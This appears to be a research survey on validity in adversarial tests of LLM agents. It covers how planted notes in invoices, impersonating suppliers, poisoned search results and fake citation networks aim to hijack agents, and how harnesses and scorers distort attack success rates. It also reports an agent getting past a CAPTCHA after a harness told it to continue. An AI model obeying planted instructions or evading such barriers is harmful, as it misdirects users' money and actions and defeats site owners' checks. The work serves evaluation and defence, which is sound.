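# Validity Requirements for Adversarial Evaluations of LLM-Based Agents

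## What an adversarial test of an agent measures

An LLM-based agent is a language model with software that lets it observe and act in an environment over several steps. An adversarial evaluation exposes the agent to something hostile, such as a document with planted instructions, a manipulative customer, or a service that misbehaves, and records what the agent does. Developers treat the results as evidence of how the agent would handle such conditions in real use, for instance whether one model resists manipulation better than another or whether a new defence works.

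Most adversarial evaluations of agents report an attack success rate, the percentage of runs in which the attacker reached its goal. A run is one complete episode of an agent on one task under one condition. Its result is evidence about the model only if the attack reaches the model, the model faces a choice that the attack could sway, and the scored action is the one the model requested. When any of these requirements is not met, the software usually reports a percentage anyway.

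### The agent loop

*What Counts as the Same Task?* (Shahriyar, Barton and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose user asks it to pay an invoice to payee A. The language model inside that agent only reads and writes text, so it cannot open a file or send money itself. The harness is the software around the model that builds its prompts, reads its replies, runs its actions and handles errors. Some papers call it a scaffold. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* uses "harness" in the same sense, for the core loop and execution logic of the company's coding agent.

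The harness first writes a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions, and a list of tools, here one that opens invoices and one that makes payments. The model outputs text that calls the invoice tool. A parser turns the text into a structured action, a validator checks that the action is legal, and the harness runs it and adds the text of the invoice to the end of the prompt. The model processes the longer prompt and outputs a call to pay A. The harness parses, checks and executes that call, the payment service returns a confirmation, and the model outputs a message to the user that the job is done.

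*PROVISO* (2026), a paper on securing agents, describes an agent at step $t$ by its history of observations and actions, $h_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_t)$. The model proposes its next action from a distribution that depends on the whole history, $a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t)$. This is a problem because the history can contain both the user's request and a stranger's note at the foot of an invoice, and either can change the next action.

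*PROVISO* also separates proposing an action from committing it, which means passing it to the executor. In the agents of *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026), the model's output goes through a parser, a step that normalises the wording, and a rule validator before it reaches the game engine. If the harness cannot use the reply, it supplies a fallback action instead. So the executed action, the one that reaches the environment, may differ from the proposed action in the model's reply.

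### Where the hostility comes from

Hostile content reaches the agent in the data it works on. For example, an attacker might add a note to an invoice instructing the agent to pay a different payee. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker leaves text where the agent will read it rather than addressing the model directly. Such tests have historically been modelled on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark in which agents work in simulated email, banking, travel and workspace environments. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) summarises its three measures: how often the agent completes the user's task with no attack present, how often it does so under attack, and how often the attacker achieves their specific goal.

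An attacker conversing with an agent can adapt to its replies. For example, someone posing as a supplier could tell the agent that the bank details have changed, plead an urgent deadline, and try a new story when the agent hesitates. *TACT-Bench* (2026) tests tool-using agents against adaptive conversational threats of this sort. *ProofAgent Harness* (Bousetouane, 2026) runs multi-turn adversarial conversations with agents for customer support, medical triage, privacy and security, and code generation.

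The environment can also go wrong without containing hostile text. If the payment service times out after taking the money, for example, the assistant must choose between paying again and checking the account. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, built a data-extraction benchmark whose mock service injects temporary errors, duplicate records and distractor rows not mentioned in the prompt. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, put a proxy between the agent and its tools. The proxy inserts false passages into search results, or adds fake papers to a citation network to make the agent loop until its step budget runs out.

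Each of these routes to the agent is an attack channel, and resistance on one is weak evidence of resistance on another. *ANGLER* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, found that GPT-6.1 Sol engaged with hostile page content at most 5.4% of the time under any of four attack types, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at most 2.3%. Direct prompt injection still succeeded 32.5% of the time against GPT-6.1 Sol and 32.9% against Claude Sonnet 5.5.

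Some changes to the environment look like attacks but actually change the task. Shahriyar and colleagues contrast the hostile note with an edit that replaces the invoice's trusted payee, A, with B. The note leaves A as the correct payee, but the edit makes B correct, so an agent that then pays B has done its job. They propose a contract that checks each altered case before any agent runs. The case must be well formed, the edit must be one that the evaluation allows, the facts that define the task must be unchanged, and the agent must still be able to finish the task. When they chose test cases by textual similarity to the original, a long-used shortcut in adversarial language research, attacks on Mistral-7B appeared to succeed on all 64 test tasks. On 38 of those tasks, every apparent success came from a case in which the task itself had changed.

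### From attack to score

For a single decision, the path from attack to score runs $Z \rightarrow X \rightarrow P \rightarrow A \rightarrow Y$.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| $Z$ | Attack condition, which the experimenter sets | The invoice carries the hostile note ($Z=1$) or does not ($Z=0$, a clean run) |
| $X$ | Content in the model's context when it decides | The invoice text as the model receives it |
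| $P$ | Proposed action | The model's reply asks to pay A, to pay B, or to check with the user |
| $A$ | Executed action | The order that the payment service receives |
| $Y$ | Score | 1 if the money went to B, otherwise 0 |

In a longer run the chain repeats, since each executed action changes the environment, which supplies part of the next $X$. The experimenter sets $Z$ and observes $Y$, but people usually want to know how $P$ depends on $X$, in the middle of the chain. The chain can break in three ways that leave this question unanswered.

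*Coverage* fails when the attack never reaches a relevant decision. The harness might cut off long documents just before the note, or the assistant might pay from the details in the user's message and never open the invoice. Either way, the run lacks exposure, which requires the attack to enter the model's context before the decision it was meant to affect. Shahriyar and colleagues checked for exposure in 2,592 hostile runs on AgentDojo tasks with four small open models, and found the inserted text in the tool messages of only 1,089.

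*Informativeness* fails when the action or the score could not have come out differently. If the payment tool accepts only payee A, no note can make the agent send money to B. Zhang and colleagues require both that choices vary, $\mathrm{Var}(A) > 0$, and that the choice change the expected score, meaning $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid a] \neq \mathbb{E}[Y \mid a']$ for at least two actions $a$ and $a'$. A model that resists every note also shows no variation, so its own runs cannot show whether the test could have detected a failure. Showing that $Y=1$ was possible requires another agent, perhaps a simple script that obeys every note.

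*Ownership* fails when $A$ did not come from the model. The model may request a payment to B that a guard in the harness blocks, or it may produce output that the harness cannot parse and replaces with a fallback such as "hold the payment". In both cases $Y=0$, which may be good evidence for a claim about the whole product, including the guard, but is not evidence that the model resisted. Zhang and colleagues write the condition as $D_{\text{claimed}} \subseteq D_{\text{model}}$, meaning that the decisions a benchmark is claimed to measure must be among those the harness leaves to the model.

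### What the attack success rate counts

Shaw defines the rate over a set $S_a$ of attack scenarios as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{|S_a|} \sum_{s \in S_a} \mathbb{1}\left[G_s(C(s))\right] \times 100\%,$$

where $C(s)$ is the list of tool calls executed in scenario $s$ and $G_s$ is a test that comes out true when those calls achieve the attacker's goal. It is the average of $Y$ over the attack runs. $X$ and $P$ do not appear in it, so a broken chain leaves no trace in the result.

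The measured attack success rate depends heavily on $G_s$. The benchmark that Shaw audited recorded a success whenever the agent called the tool the attacker wanted it to call, regardless of what the agent used it for. By that rule, an assistant that correctly pays A counts as hijacked when the attacker wanted it to pay B, because both payments use the same tool. When Shaw rescored 258 recorded attack runs by the arguments of the calls, the success rate dropped from 21.7% to 1.2%.

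The denominator of an attack success rate also matters. In one set of Mistral-7B runs in the study by Shahriyar and colleagues, 82 of 450 attacks succeeded, or 18%. Counted by task, where one success among a task's several attacks is enough, the same runs give 45 of 64 tasks, or 70%. Both rates are correct, but the first measures how often an attack works and the second measures how many tasks have an attack that works. Readers cannot tell which one an "attack success rate" refers to unless the denominator is given.

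*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability is undefined until someone specifies what counts as success, which distribution of attack goals is of interest, and under what conditions the attacker works. Two rates can be compared if their underlying quantities are comparable (conceptual coherence) and each rate is a sound measurement of its own quantity (measurement validity). Ranking two medical treatments by comparing three-year survival under one with two-year survival under the other would fail the first condition. The paper's examples are jailbreaks, attempts to get a chatbot to break its rules, but the argument applies directly to agents.

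### Validity belongs to the inference

Psychologists stopped calling tests themselves valid some decades ago. Messick's 1995 article *Validity of Psychological Assessment* holds that validity is a property of the meaning of the scores, not of the test. If a guard rather than the model prevented the payments, the same hundred runs in which the assistant never paid B might amply support "this product withstands these notes" without supporting "this model withstands these notes".

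Messick named two main threats to validity. The first is construct underrepresentation, where a test leaves out part of what it is supposed to measure. This happens when a suite repeats one crude note dozens of times and its owners report on resistance to manipulation in general. The second is construct-irrelevant variance, where scores change for reasons unrelated to the attribute being measured. A guard or a fallback introduces this variance when the attribute is the model's own judgement.

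Later work in this tradition lays the inference out as an argument in which each link needs its own evidence. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the usual links, from an observed performance to a score, from the score to similar tasks, from those tasks to performance in the real domain, and from there to a decision. For the invoice assistant, these links run from a payment log to $Y$, from forty-odd test invoices to others like them, from test invoices to a working accounts department, and from there to a decision to let the assistant handle real money. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies the method to machine-learning benchmarks and recommends stating the intended inference, specifying the conditions under which it holds, and then narrowing it to what the evidence supports. Coverage, informativeness and ownership are conditions of this kind for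 the inference from $Y$ to the model's behaviour under attack.

### What a low rate can mean

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, the standard checklist for agent benchmarks in general, which rests on two conditions. *Task validity* holds when an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the capability being tested. τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, fails this condition because an agent that returns nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks. *Outcome validity* holds when a positive evaluation result indicates success. CVE-Bench, a test of agents' hacking skill, failed this condition because it credited one kind of database attack whenever a certain command appeared in the log, whether or not the database had executed it. That error alone inflated performance by 32.5%. Of ten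 popular benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, seven violated task validity and seven violated outcome validity.

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the first condition, arguing that a score supports a claim of capability only when the whole path from task to score keeps that capability necessary for success. The equivalent for an adversarial test would be that a run ends well only if the model resisted the attack. This is much harder to arrange because an agent that malfunctions can produce the same outcome as one that resists. A crash on an ordinary task scores zero, which prompts someone to investigate, but a crash on a hostile invoice gets a perfect score because the agent has not paid B.

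A low attack success rate is therefore ambiguous in a way that a low score on a coding benchmark is not. According to Shahriyar and colleagues, the agent may have failed even the clean task, never retrieved the poisoned object, or read the attack and resisted it. Zhan and colleagues found this problem with Llama-3-70B, which fell into their citation traps least often of the five agents they tested. Only eight of its runs (1.8%) used the tools enough to count as engaging with the task, and seven of those ended in the trap. Zhan and colleagues class such an agent as untested. *TACT-Bench* uses a second model to check each run in which the attack failed for an explicit refusal, which at least separates refusals from other reasons an attack can fail.

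Broken tests can also overstate an agent's vulnerability. In the benchmark that Shaw audited, 39 of the 43 attacks never reached the agent, because the harness placed the hostile text only when a free-text field matched one of four fixed phrases. When nothing matched, the harness gave no warning, and the scenario still ran and counted as an attack trial. With this fault and the tool-name scoring, Llama 3.1 8B had a reported attack success rate of 62.8%. After the repairs, the model reached the hostile content in 41 of 43 attacks and followed it in none. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, another small model, could not produce a valid tool call on any of ten trivial tasks, and Shaw reports its security as unmeasurable. Shaw does not conclude that the Llama model is safe, even though the hostile content reached it in nearly every run, because the attacks were fixed in advance, and a cruder one, or one that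 adapted to the model, might have worked.

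## Which decisions the harness leaves to the model

A tester might stage the payment timeout from the invoice example to see whether a model pays twice. If the harness itself checks the account before resending a payment, the test can't show whether the model would. The fault never reaches the model, the supplier is paid once, and the run counts as a success. The harness is working as intended, since its engineers gave that decision to ordinary code, probably for good reason, and the code makes it the same way whichever model is used.

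Many harnesses retry failed requests, fetch long results page by page, remove duplicates and submit the finished work instead of leaving these steps to the model. A faulty or hostile service makes the same steps harder, and Zhang and colleagues call the choices involved execution-critical decisions. Before any run, testers can list the decisions that the test is claimed to measure, $D_{\text{claimed}}$, and those that the harness leaves to the model, $D_{\text{model}}$, and check that $D_{\text{claimed}} \subseteq D_{\text{model}}$. The timeout test fails this check because the choice between paying again and checking the account is in $D_{\text{claimed}}$ but not in $D_{\text{model}}$, and more runs will not fix that.

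### A benchmark that a script could pass

Zhang and colleagues arrived at this condition by auditing ComtradeBench, their own data-extraction benchmark with a faulty mock service. Its agent collects trade records using three tools, which read the task, fetch a page of records, and submit the result. Across the ten tasks, the service refuses requests, returns temporary server errors, repeats rows, changes the order of rows between requests, and adds summary rows that would inflate a total. In task T9, the faults intensify as the agent makes progress. The task name and a random seed determine all the data, so the correct set of records is always known.

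The tools stay the same throughout, but the harness around them comes in three levels.

- **L0** is the harness as released. Its code retries after faults, loops through the pages, removes duplicates, drops summary rows and submits the result. The model fills in slots in a template, such as which query to run.
- **L1** keeps the paging and the writing of the final file in code. The model decides only whether to retry or skip a page after a fault.
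- **L2** leaves everything to the model, including typing out every cleaned record in the call that submits them.

The benchmark is meant to measure five decisions: retrying, paging, removing duplicates, dropping summary rows, and submitting. L0 leaves none of these to the model, and L2 leaves all five.

The original leaderboard used L0. The release page, *ComtradeBench*, reports that Kimi and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both average 97.5 out of 100, with identical scores on each of the ten tasks. A rule-based script with no language model averages 96.8, ahead of GPT-5 at 93.2 and Llama 3.3 70B at 89.3. *ComtradeBench* treats the script's score as confirmation that the environment is "well-calibrated and solvable". It also highlights Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that scored 97.2 with no special training, as nearly level with frontier models.

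The audit attributes these numbers to the harness. A script can match a frontier model when the harness makes the decisions that determine the score. On the task with many pages, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.3 70B received byte-identical scores on every seed, although the two models are unrelated and differ tenfold in size.

### A scorer that accepted invented records

ComtradeBench also had a fault in its scorer. The rubric gives 30 of its 100 points for correctness, which the release page defines as having all expected rows with the right values. The code instead compared the number of submitted rows with the number the agent had declared. No part of the rubric compared the submission with the true records.

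Zhang and colleagues ran three handmade submissions through this scorer, each with the same tidy log. The correct set of 2,345 records scored 0.987 out of 1, and so did a set of 2,345 invented records with plausible values and made-up identifiers. An empty file scored 0.648. On a smaller task, attaching a contradictory report to the correct records lowered the score by 0.398, while inventing the records behind a well-formed report did not lower it at all.

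*ComtradeBench* awarded 15 points for handling faults, but the agent earned them by mentioning retries in a log. The harness performed the retries; as the developers wrote, "the loop already does that". According to the release page, Kimi got 0 of these points on two tasks with an 8,000-token context window and 12 with a 128,000-token window. The harness had retried in both cases, but Kimi's notes about the retries dropped out of the shorter window before it could log them.

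### Two propositions

Zhang and colleagues write $S(m, c, j)$ for the score of model $m$ in harness $c$ under scorer $j$. A leaderboard fixes the harness and scorer at some $c_0$ and $j_0$, and its readers treat the resulting score as a property of $m$. The two propositions give conditions under which that interpretation fails and conditions under which it holds.

*Proposition 1 (non-identifiability).* Suppose the harness makes every execution-critical decision, and the scorer looks only at the form of the submission and the agent's report about itself. Then

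$$S(m, c_0, j_0) = S(m', c_0, j_0)$$

for any two models $m$ and $m'$ that fill in the template equivalently, and no calculation on the leaderboard recovers a property of the model.

The assumption about the harness alone implies the tie, because if two models lead to identical submissions, any deterministic scorer, however good, gives them the same score. The assumption about the scorer matters when submissions differ, because it means a difference in score need not reflect a difference in the data.

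The qualification about filling in the template matters more than it seems to. On T9, GPT-5 scored 75.7 where Kimi and Claude scored 97.5, and Llama scored 18.7 in one run but 97.5 and 94.5 in two reruns. The released leaderboard was therefore not entirely independent of the model, and Zhang and colleagues go too far in applying the proposition's conclusion to the whole released configuration. The conclusion explains the ties, which cover most of the tasks, but not the T9 gap. GPT-5 made two tool calls in 223 seconds and lost points for efficiency and for its thin log. The audit attributes the gap to the harness, the use of a single seed, and a slow model working against a step budget.

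*Proposition 2 (identification).* Suppose the model makes every execution-critical decision, and the scorer is criterion-valid, meaning that $S$ rises strictly with the true quality of the submitted work. Then the seed and the model's decisions determine the score, so two models that score differently on the same seed must have made different decisions.

This is a claim about behaviour in particular runs, and a model may behave differently in another run. In 30 runs of the duplicates task, GPT-4o received the same prompts and began with the same mistake, requesting page 0 from a service that numbers its pages from 1. It then solved the task 14 times and failed 16 times. A difference between two models on one seed could therefore be due to chance.

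The other weak point is the word "every", because whoever lists the execution-critical decisions can miss one. One ComtradeBench task requires the agent to submit 750 rows in a single call, at about 54 tokens a row. The harness allowed 6,000 tokens of output, or 12,000 for reasoning models, so no model could submit more than about 30% of the records. Even at L2, the harness still controlled the length of the output. Zhang and colleagues found this when they audited whether the tasks were solvable, and they dropped the task from their averages.

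### Repairing one fault, then both

The natural way to repair the scorer is to compare the submission with the true records. Zhang and colleagues use $F_1$, which is 1 when the agent submits exactly the right records and falls when records are missing or wrong. To isolate the effect of each repair, they ran seven models on the duplicates task at L0 and L2, with five seeds in each condition, and scored every run with both the original scorer and $F_1$.

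| Harness | Model | $F_1$ | Original scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Each of the seven models | 1.000 | 0.987 |
| L2 | Claude Fable 5 | 1.000 | 0.902 |
| L2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.948 |
| L2 | GPT-5 | 1.000 | 0.768 |
| L2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.000 | 0.781 |
| L2 | GPT-4o | 0.400 | 0.614 |
| L2 | GPT-4o mini | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| L2 | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.000 | 0.523 |

Repairing only the scorer leaves all seven models tied, now at 1.000. These scores are correct because every submission was perfect, but the harness produced the submissions. On each seed, the submitted files were identical across all seven models.

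Repairing only the harness separates the models, but the original scorer then grades them badly. It puts Claude Sonnet 4.6 well above GPT-5, though both submitted exactly the right records every time. It also gives Llama 0.523 for submissions that contained no correct records. Someone who made only this repair might well believe the new ranking.

After both repairs, the scores range from 1.000 to 0.000. This result is coarse, since it covers one task and four of the seven models still tie for the top score. A separate, larger run at L2, with eight models, five tasks and ten seeds per task, gives more detailed results. Claude Fable 5 averaged 0.974, three other models scored between 0.92 and 0.95, GPT-4o averaged 0.805, and Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-7B both scored 0.000. The small model that had seemed to perform almost as well as the frontier models never made a valid submission after the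 harness stopped submitting for it.

### The objection that a bare harness tests clerical skill

At L1, where code writes the final file, Llama's runs collected about 83% of the records. At L2, Llama fetched rows and then submitted an empty list. It scored zero because it failed to copy out the data, a clerical job that a sensible engineer would leave to code. A score of zero at L2 therefore does not mean that a model made bad decisions under adverse conditions.

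GPT-4o's failures on the duplicates task are a similar case. In all 14 successful runs, it removed the duplicates perfectly. In the 16 failures, it never obtained any rows because it kept repeating its request for page 0. The service had rejected that request with the same "retry" flag it used for temporary faults, so the model was arguably following instructions. These failures reflect trouble recovering from a misleading error, which is worth measuring but is different from the duplicate removal the task is named for.

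L1 was meant to deal with this by isolating a single decision, but no model chose to skip a page in the main experiment, so L1 could not compare the models' judgement. Zhang and colleagues suggest submitting in chunks or submitting only record identifiers, but have not tried either. Both changes would reduce the clerical work and leave all five decisions with the model.

Another approach is to measure the clerical part and report it separately. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study by a different group, defines a valid completion as a run that ends normally and produces output the evaluator can score, whether or not the answer is right. On AgentSkillOS, a benchmark in which agents use supplied skills to produce files, the model MiniMax M3 averaged 36.4 out of 100 in the Codex CLI harness. Just over a third of its runs were valid completions, and those averaged almost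 95. The low average therefore came mostly from runs that did not finish properly. The higher figure probably overstates the model's ability, because the runs that finish may be the easier ones.

A model's clerical errors distort results more in tests of prompt injection, because these tests count them as resistance, just as they do crashes. Moving decisions from the harness to a weak model can therefore make the model look more secure.

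### Harnesses in wider use

ComtradeBench is an extreme case, and Zhang and colleagues already suspected trouble with it. To see whether the problem was more general, they turned to τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark on which an idle agent passes many of the airline tasks. Its scorer worked correctly in their trials. It checks the final state of the database, and corrupting one database write lowered a successful run's score from 1.0 to 0.0. τ-bench also comes with four harnesses, and the researchers ran three models on the same 15 retail tasks in each, changing only the setting that selects the harness.

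| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| tool-calling | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| few-shot | 0.733 | 0.533 | 0.600 |
| act | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| react | 0.533 | 0.467 | 0.400 |

GPT-4o's average reward changed by 0.267, or four tasks in 15. GPT-4o tied with Sonnet under act and came last under react, so the models' ranking depended on the tester's choice of harness.

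The evidence is thin because each cell holds only one trial of each task. When the auditors reran Sonnet under tool-calling with nothing changed, its reward rose from 0.733 to 0.867. No model's gap between its highest- and lowest-scoring harnesses was statistically significant. A change in reward also doesn't show that a harness took a decision away from the model. The tool-calling harness ends the run when the model writes a malformed call and react does not, a difference that does concern who decides what happens after an error. But a differently worded prompt could also change scores while leaving every decision with the model. Zhang and colleagues accept that they measured variation between harnesses here, and that a controlled transfer of decisions on τ-bench has yet to be done.

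Newer and larger comparisons show the same sensitivity. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested current models in several general-purpose harnesses. On 63 hard command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 in the OpenHands harness and 19 in one called PI, while GPT-6 Astra solved 31 and 38. Claude therefore led by 8 percentage points in OpenHands and trailed by 30 in PI. Each task had only one counted run, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but a drop of 17 tasks is large for a change of harness alone.

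Unlike L0, these harnesses leave most responses to failure to the model. Li and colleagues examined 192 failures to which the agent could respond, and the model started the response in 180 of them. The harnesses controlled other decisions, mainly when to give up and how long to wait. OpenHands stopped 55 runs because the model had repeated the same failing action. PI sets no time limit on commands by default, and 34 of its runs hung on a final command that never returned. A model that never receives notice of a fault has no chance to recover from it, so a score of zero on such a run is poor evidence that the model is unable to recover.

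The decision to end a run can also matter for safety. In one task, GPT-6 Astra met a CAPTCHA, a check that websites use to keep out automated visitors. In three harnesses, it stopped and asked the user to complete the check. Two of the harnesses ended the run there, with a score of zero. The third, openJiuwen, automatically sent a generic message telling the model to continue, and sent it again when the model stopped a second time. The model then found a way through the check, finished the task and earned full marks. On a test of whether it respects such barriers, the model would have passed in two harnesses and failed in the third, although it had first stopped and asked the user in all three.

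### Returning the decision or relabelling the score

When a tester attributes a decision to the model but the harness makes it, Zhang and colleagues see only two remedies. The tester can return the decision to the model, as L2 does, or keep the harness and report the score as the whole system's.

The first suits a claim about the model, for example when a developer wants to know whether a new version handles faults better than the old one. It requires the task to stay the same. If removing the harness's code also changes what the agent has to accomplish, the new score measures something different, and the audit's rules do not allow any claim about the model. The 750-row submission shows how easily this happens.

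The second remedy is better for many readers of a test. A company that buys an invoice assistant will run it with the duplicate-payment check, so an attacker will face both the model and the check. Testing without the check would score a product that nobody uses, and might lead the buyer to reject a model for a weakness that the check already covers. Li and colleagues also argue for evaluating the model, harness and task together.

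However, a system-level score applies only to the system tested, and it can be badly wrong for the same model in another system. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo et al., 2026) tested indirect prompt injection on agents in a simple harness that lets the model run one shell command per turn. It then repeated 456 successful cases in Claude Code or Codex CLI, two commercial coding harnesses, with the same model, task and attack. The attack succeeded again in 102 cases (22.4%).

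That figure probably overstates the protection that the commercial harnesses provide. Nguyen and colleagues selected the cases because the attack had worked once, and some would have failed on a second try even in the original harness. Some agents also seem to have performed worse in the commercial harnesses, and an agent that gets little done gives an attacker fewer opportunities. GPT-4o mini completed the user's task in 20.5% of its repeats in Claude Code and 13.6% in Codex CLI, compared with 62.6% of its attacked runs in the original harness.

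A system-level score also cannot tell a developer which part to improve. Zhang and Chang (2026), in *Component Replacement in LLM Agents*, write $\mu(d, r)$ for the average outcome with a rule $d$ that makes some decision and a response policy $r$ that determines what follows from it. When a developer replaces both, the gain splits into two parts:

$$\mu(d_1, r_1) - \mu(d_0, r_0) = \left[\mu(d_1, r_1) - \mu(d_0, r_1)\right] + \left[\mu(d_0, r_1) - \mu(d_0, r_0)\right].$$

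The first bracket is the effect of the new rule and the second is the effect of the new response. Calculating either requires a run with the old rule and the new response, which a team comparing two finished products will not have. In one study in Zhang and Chang's review, completion rates improved after the researchers added a monitor that warned an agent of faults and supplied information for recovering from them. Moving the same number of warnings to other points in the run made no detectable difference, so the benefit seems to have come from the information rather than the monitor's detection of faults. Controls like this are uncommon. Only nine of the 33 comparisons of completed tasks that Zhang and Chang examined had a documented response policy that stayed the same.

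Relabelling a score as a measurement of a particular model in a particular harness does not fix a bad scorer. Zhang and colleagues accept that label for τ-bench scores because τ-bench checks real outcomes. They reject it for ComtradeBench as released because its scorer gave full credit to invented records, so a high score could show at most that the agent had submitted a well-formed report.

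## Covering the agent's decision points

Once a tester knows which decisions the harness leaves to the model, they still need to find out which of those decisions the attacks reach. In a hundred hostile runs, the invoice assistant might choose a payee every time but face a payment timeout only four times, and a single attack success rate would not show this difference. To record it, the tester needs to list the decision points, the steps at which the agent must choose among actions that lead to different results, and cross-reference them with the attack channels.

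### Listing the decisions

A list of an agent's decision points can start with its tools, because the agent can change its environment only by calling them. Each tool that changes something implies at least two decisions: whether to call it and what arguments to give it. *METAPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit that turns ordinary agent benchmarks into tests of indirect prompt injection, and its first stages can be used to list decisions. A language model reads the log of a clean run and picks out the *necessary writes*, which are the calls that change the environment and that the task requires. It then traces each one back to the *necessary reads* that supplied its inputs.

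In one example, a user asks the agent to request dinner money from friends who have not yet paid. The payment requests are necessary writes. The user's note about the dinner and the list of past transactions are necessary reads, because they determine whom to ask and for how much. Anything else the agent reads is an accidental read, which can still carry an attack. The trace therefore shows both the agent's decisions and the channels that lead to them.

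It also identifies who wrote each piece of text, which helps separate attacks from changes to the task. MetaPI includes an attack in text the agent must read for its task only if the attack asks for something beyond the writer's authority. For example, a job applicant may describe their skills in a résumé, but a line telling the agent to hire them is an attack.

Clean runs are an incomplete source, because some decisions come up only when something goes wrong. No timeout appears in the log of a payment that worked. The harness code is more useful here, since its error handlers and limits show what the developers expected to go wrong. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, wrote an analysis program that finds the parts of a harness that depend on the model's output. For an agent $A$, they define this LLM-dependent harness code as

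$$\mathrm{LDH}(A) = \{\, h \in \mathcal{H}(A) \mid \exists s \in \mathcal{S}_{\mathrm{LLM}} : s \rightarrow_d h \,\},$$

where $\mathcal{H}(A)$ is the set of statements in the harness, $\mathcal{S}_{\mathrm{LLM}}$ is the set of statements that call a model, and $s \rightarrow_d h$ means that $h$ depends on $s$, directly or through other statements. The dependence can concern the data that $h$ uses or whether $h$ runs at all.

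In the ten open-source agents that Xiong and colleagues studied, this code made up 22% of the lines and 32% of the branches on average. They sampled 700 branch conditions and classified them by hand. Almost half only checked whether a value was present or had the right structure, so not every branch is a decision point. But 14% controlled the course of the run and 7% handled recovery from errors, and a tester can trace those back to choices that a clean log would not contain.

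Logs of hostile runs add decisions that nobody foresaw, including actions that only an attack would prompt, such as emailing someone a password. They also help when an agent's tool list is uninformative, as in INFUSE, where every decision goes through the shell. Nguyen and colleagues log each step as one of 15 event types: 12 for things the agent reads, such as configuration files and error messages, and three for things it writes.

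### The coverage table

Suppose the tester's list for the invoice assistant has five decisions and three attack channels, which makes 15 cells. Each cell needs four entries.

- *Possible*: whether an attack on this channel could enter the model's context before this decision.
- *Attempted*: the number of runs in which the tester set up an attack aimed at this decision.
- *Delivered*: the number of runs in which a tool result or message brought the attack to the harness.
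- *Read*: the number of runs in which the attack was in the model's context when the model made the decision.

A run counts as exposed only if the model read the attack. The table below gives the furthest stage that any run in each cell reached.

| Decision | Note in the invoice | Supplier's email | Payment service's messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the payee | Read | Read | Impossible |
| Choose the account to pay from | Read | Read | Impossible |
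| Pay at once or ask the user | Read | Attempted | Impossible |
| Respond to a timeout | Read | Attempted | Read |
| Report back to the user | Not tried | Not tried | Delivered |

Three cells are impossible because the payment service sends nothing until the agent has tried to pay. The tester attempted attacks in ten of the 12 possible cells. In two, the agent got everything it needed from the invoice and never opened the hostile email. In another, the payment service returned the hostile text, but the harness cut it off while shortening a long message. The attack reached the model before the decision in the remaining seven, so coverage is 7/12, or 58%. Counting attempts instead would give 10/12, or 83%, and the three cells in which the attack never reached the model would look like successful resistance.

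An automatic check for exposure has to search the prompt that the model received for that decision. A search of the tool's output can match text that the harness cut or rewrote before the model saw it, and a search of the whole log can match a hostile email that the agent opened only after it had paid.

### Decisions that few runs reach

A cell counts as covered after a single exposed run, so the table also needs the number of exposed runs for each cell. Suppose the tester makes 200 runs with a hostile note in the invoice and no attack succeeds. All 200 reach the choice of payee, but only 20 reach a timeout with the note in context.

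If an attack succeeds with probability $p$ each time the agent faces the timeout, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no success in $n$ exposed runs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

The bound is 1.5% with $n = 200$ and 13.9% with $n = 20$. The data are therefore consistent with an attack that works about one time in seven at the timeout, although the report of the test might read "no successes in 200 runs". The formula is the one-sided form of the Clopper–Pearson interval. The two-sided 95% interval for $n = 20$ is wider and ends at 16.8%. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for checking whether an agent has got worse after a change, uses the Clopper–Pearson interval for its formal guarantees.

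The 1.5% figure correctly bounds how often the attack succeeds per run started, as long as agents in real use also encounter a timeout about one time in ten. An attacker who can cause timeouts would break that condition.

Getting the bound for the timeout below 5% takes 59 exposed runs, or about 590 runs in total if one in ten reaches the timeout. Starting each run close to the decision takes less compute. When searching for effective attacks, MetaPI replays the actions of a clean run up to the point where the hostile text appears, then lets the model continue from there. For its final results, it runs every task from the first step because some defences rely on a plan or record that they build up during the run. Replayed runs also show only how the model decides after one particular history.

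Time or cost limits can unintentionally end a run before the agent reaches its later decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate of the 19 models in INFUSE, at 3.2%. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to a cost cap that cut its runs short, and warn against treating the figure as evidence of robustness.

### How two benchmarks record exposure and gaps

MetaPI uses a clean run to choose the text that each attack will replace. When a tool result in the hostile run contains that text, the software swaps in the hostile version. If the agent takes a different route and the text never appears, the software records the attack as not delivered. Wang and colleagues count these cases separately for each defence. The table gives their counts for 48 attacks on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated consumer apps.

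| Defence | Attacks that never reached their position | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 24 |
| PromptArmor | 0 | 17 |
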